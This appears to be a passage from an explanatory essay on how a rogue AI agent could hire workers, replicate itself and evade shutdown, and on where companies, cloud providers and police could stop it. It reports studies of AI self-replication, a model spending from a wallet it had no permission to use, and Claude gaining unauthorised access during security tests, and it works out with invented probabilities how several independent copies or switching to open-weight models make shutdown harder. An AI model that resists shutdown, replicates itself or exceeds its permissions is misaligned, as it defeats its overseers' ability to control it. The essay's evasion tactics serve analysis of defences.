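A rogue AI agent could gain some of its workers' trust by hiring them through a site like RentAHuman, which holds payments in escrow and whose suggested jobs include inspecting a shopfront and collecting a package. But the company would then have a record of the agent's account, its payments and everyone it hired there. Investigators could learn about the entire workforce from that one company, which Russian police could never do with a Hydra shop's couriers.

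Workers might also report an AI more readily than couriers reported shops. A courier who went to the police was confessing to a crime that carried at least four years in prison. Someone paid to hold up a sign risks nothing by telling the police or a journalist about it. An agent might keep its workers quiet by giving them criminal jobs, but then police would have a reason to look for them and would be likely to arrest them.

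A rogue agent would also be vulnerable to cheating by its workers. The AI shopkeepers described earlier were easy to trick, and a rogue agent could not take a dishonest worker to court.

An AI that rented computers would leave hosting and payment records no matter what its hired workers did. Prosecutors used the same kinds of business records against Pavlov.

An agent could not avoid this by stealing money. Huffman quotes a news report about an internal OpenAI research model that paid fees on a test network from a cryptocurrency wallet it did not have permission to use. The tokens had little real value, but the incident is evidence that an agent may spend money it has no right to and that its developer can find out.

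### More than one way to the core

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much the workers' silence is worth. Suppose that investigators can try to reach an agent's core through its workers, its payments or its hosting, and that these attempts succeed with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*. If the three are independent, investigators fail only when every one of them fails:

chance of reaching the core = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)

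Each extra route to shutting down the agent puts it in more danger, because only one has to work. In the earlier courier calculation, extra links protected the people at the top, because police had to get through several in a row. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Situation | Workers | Payments | Hosting | Chance of reaching the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers know a little | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 62% |
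| Workers know nothing | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 58% |
| Workers know nothing, but their wages leave more payments to trace | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 70% |
| Workers know nothing, and hosting is half as easy to trace | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 44% |

Making the workers completely ignorant lowers the agent's risk by only four percentage points, because it closes just one of the three routes. The second row also describes an agent that hires nobody, so completely ignorant workers make the agent no safer than having no workers. If their wages create extra records, as in the third row, the agent is worse off than if it had hired nobody.

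The payment and hosting routes may not be independent, though this would not make the workers' silence more valuable. If payments led to the core only in cases where hosting would have too, the 58 percent would fall to 40. If the two never succeeded in the same case, it would rise to 70. A partial payment record and a partial hosting record might also together identify a customer whom neither could identify alone.

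Running several copies of an agent changes the result much more. Suppose each copy has its own hosting and payments, and investigators have a 58 percent chance of reaching any one of them. Their chance of reaching every copy would be 34 percent with two copies, 7 percent with five, and less than half a percent with ten. But if the ten copies shared a wallet or a hosting account, reaching one might expose them all.

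### Could the copies survive?

In 2024, the research group METR (formerly ARC Evals) described this danger in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. According to Air and colleagues, METR treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. RepliBench, released in 2025, measures some of the skills involved.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench tests, while two models had passed 60 percent by summer 2025. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at copying themselves onto computers and staying there. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory.

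RepliBench tests each skill separately, so its scores are hard to translate into a chance of survival. If a model succeeded 60 percent of the time at each of four independent stages, it would get through all four about 13 percent of the time.

Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade have since tested the whole sequence by telling AI agents to break into a server, copy a model onto it and start the copy. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 percent. One open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, spread from a single instruction through a chain of four machines on three continents in less than three hours.

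The 81 percent is for Claude installing a different company's model, because Claude has no access to its own weights. The best result for a model copying itself was 33 percent. The servers were also easy targets. Each had one deliberate flaw, no defensive software and login details stored where an intruder could find them, and the agents knew which server to attack. Air and colleagues think finding suitable servers on the real internet is probably the main obstacle.

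Small models might need only much cheaper equipment. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic in which a small model got itself working on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of this class could do many of the steps needed to spread across devices such as TV boxes, but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order. Stronger models completed the whole process in a simplified test. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they will be able to do the same by the end of 2026. The number of copies might double only every few days, but there would be no central point to shut off.

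Security experts disagree about how worrying this is. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the research an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive had warned a month earlier that AI could take over "the entire internet" within a year. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said the likelihood was unknown but not zero.

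Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* objected that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored network would create suspicious traffic. This is a good reason to doubt that the largest models could spread unnoticed, but a weaker one for small models, the ones Zhou and Freeman are worried about.

But small models would be worse at managing people. Even Luna, the AI shop manager, needed a reminder of its own attendance policy, and a model small enough for a TV box would presumably have more trouble managing 40 dishonest strangers. For now, the AI that would be hardest to shut down is also one of the least able to employ anyone. The models best suited to managing workers need expensive computers, which are easier to find. Better small models would weaken this trade-off.

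A model that can spread will not necessarily try to. According to Air and colleagues, AISI has not seen models spontaneously try to replicate themselves in its tests, although other researchers have provoked models into trying. In their safety rules, Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, and OpenAI tracked it as a capability that could hold up a release. Neither company's rules use it that way now, even though models' measured ability to replicate has risen.

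### When a company runs the model

The situation is different if the agent depends on a model that it cannot copy. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models on their own computers, and customers send requests over the internet. An agent built on such a service is a program and some text files that tell it what to do. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that these files are far easier to copy than weights, and warns that agents of this kind could spread like computer viruses. But agents this portable also depend more on outside services.

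Every decision by such an agent passes through the company that runs the model. That company can read the instructions the agent writes to its workers and can close the agent's account, even if the workers know as little as any courier. Hydra would have been in a similar position if the data centre that billed Pavlov's firm could have read every message between Hydra and its shops. If the company had an 80 percent chance of noticing and acting, adding this route to the second row of the table would raise the chance of reaching the core from 58 to 92 percent.

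Companies do cut off people who misuse their services. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* covers operations that Anthropic said it had detected and shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks and state surveillance. Humans ran these operations, but a rogue agent using the same service would face the same checks. Because these are only the cases Anthropic detected, they don't show how many it missed.

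A company with access to all the evidence may still fail to notice the important part in time. In another search, Anthropic looked through about 141,000 records of its models' work for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, and found three. It later discovered that the search had overlooked some records, which contained a fourth incident from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million records.

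An agent that loses access to one company's model might also switch to another company's, or to an open-weight model that no company can turn off. If it had kept its notes, it might continue with the same workers, who would notice only that the messages read a little differently. So if a company closed the agent's account without warning other companies, the agent could keep operating.

A rogue agent might instead run secretly inside an AI company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) examined agents used internally at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and found that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* traces the motive to training, which rewards models for convincing people, by whatever means they can find, that they have solved a problem. Such an agent would use the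 company's computers, so outside investigators would have no hosting bill to trace. Hiring workers would risk exposing it, because it would have to get money and messages out of the company.

### Where people could intervene

Each thing that a rogue agent depends on gives somebody an opportunity to stop it.

| Dependency | Who could act | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | AI developers, by protecting them | Nobody can recall weights that are already public |
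| A company's AI service | The company, by closing the account | The agent may move to another service or an open-weight model |
| Computing power | Data centres, cloud companies and owners of hijacked devices | Ordinary AI work can look much the same |
| Money | Banks, exchanges and hiring sites | Hijacked computers cost the agent nothing |
| Workers | Hiring sites, police and the workers themselves | Workers may not know that an AI hired them |

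Hetzscholdt argues for keeping these controls independent, so that separate organisations can withdraw an agent's weights, passwords, money, computing power and network access. The calculation above supports this, because an agent that gets past one control still has to get past the others. Independence would help less if all the organisations relied on the same warning system and it failed.

Companies that sell computing power probably have the most useful information. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual processor use and network scanning as signs of an AI copying itself. Legitimate AI developers also move large models around and run them all day, so no single sign proves much. But a cloud company can compare the activity with what it knows about the customer, which a hired worker cannot do.

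Delay favours the agent because it allows time for more copies to be made. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intrusion. If the number of copies doubled every three days, one copy would have become about ten by then, and investigators would face something closer to the half a percent in the earlier example than the 58 percent. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a laboratory study from June 2026, found that individual copies often failed but that the others could keep trying until one succeeded. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures and that governments help protect model weights.

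Hiring sites could help by screening listings, keeping good records and asking who is behind an account. Workers could help too if they had somewhere to report strange jobs, particularly jobs that involve putting something in their own name. A report about a rented server, for example, could lead directly to the machine the agent runs on, while one about an errand might lead nowhere.

If all of this failed and an AI spread around the world, the options left would be drastic. Vermeer's RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) considers using a high-altitude nuclear explosion to disable electronics, shutting down the global internet, and deploying a specialised AI against the rogue one. None of these is reliable, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), and the damage could be catastrophic. Shutting down the internet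 would also make it much harder for banks and cloud companies to help find the remaining copies.
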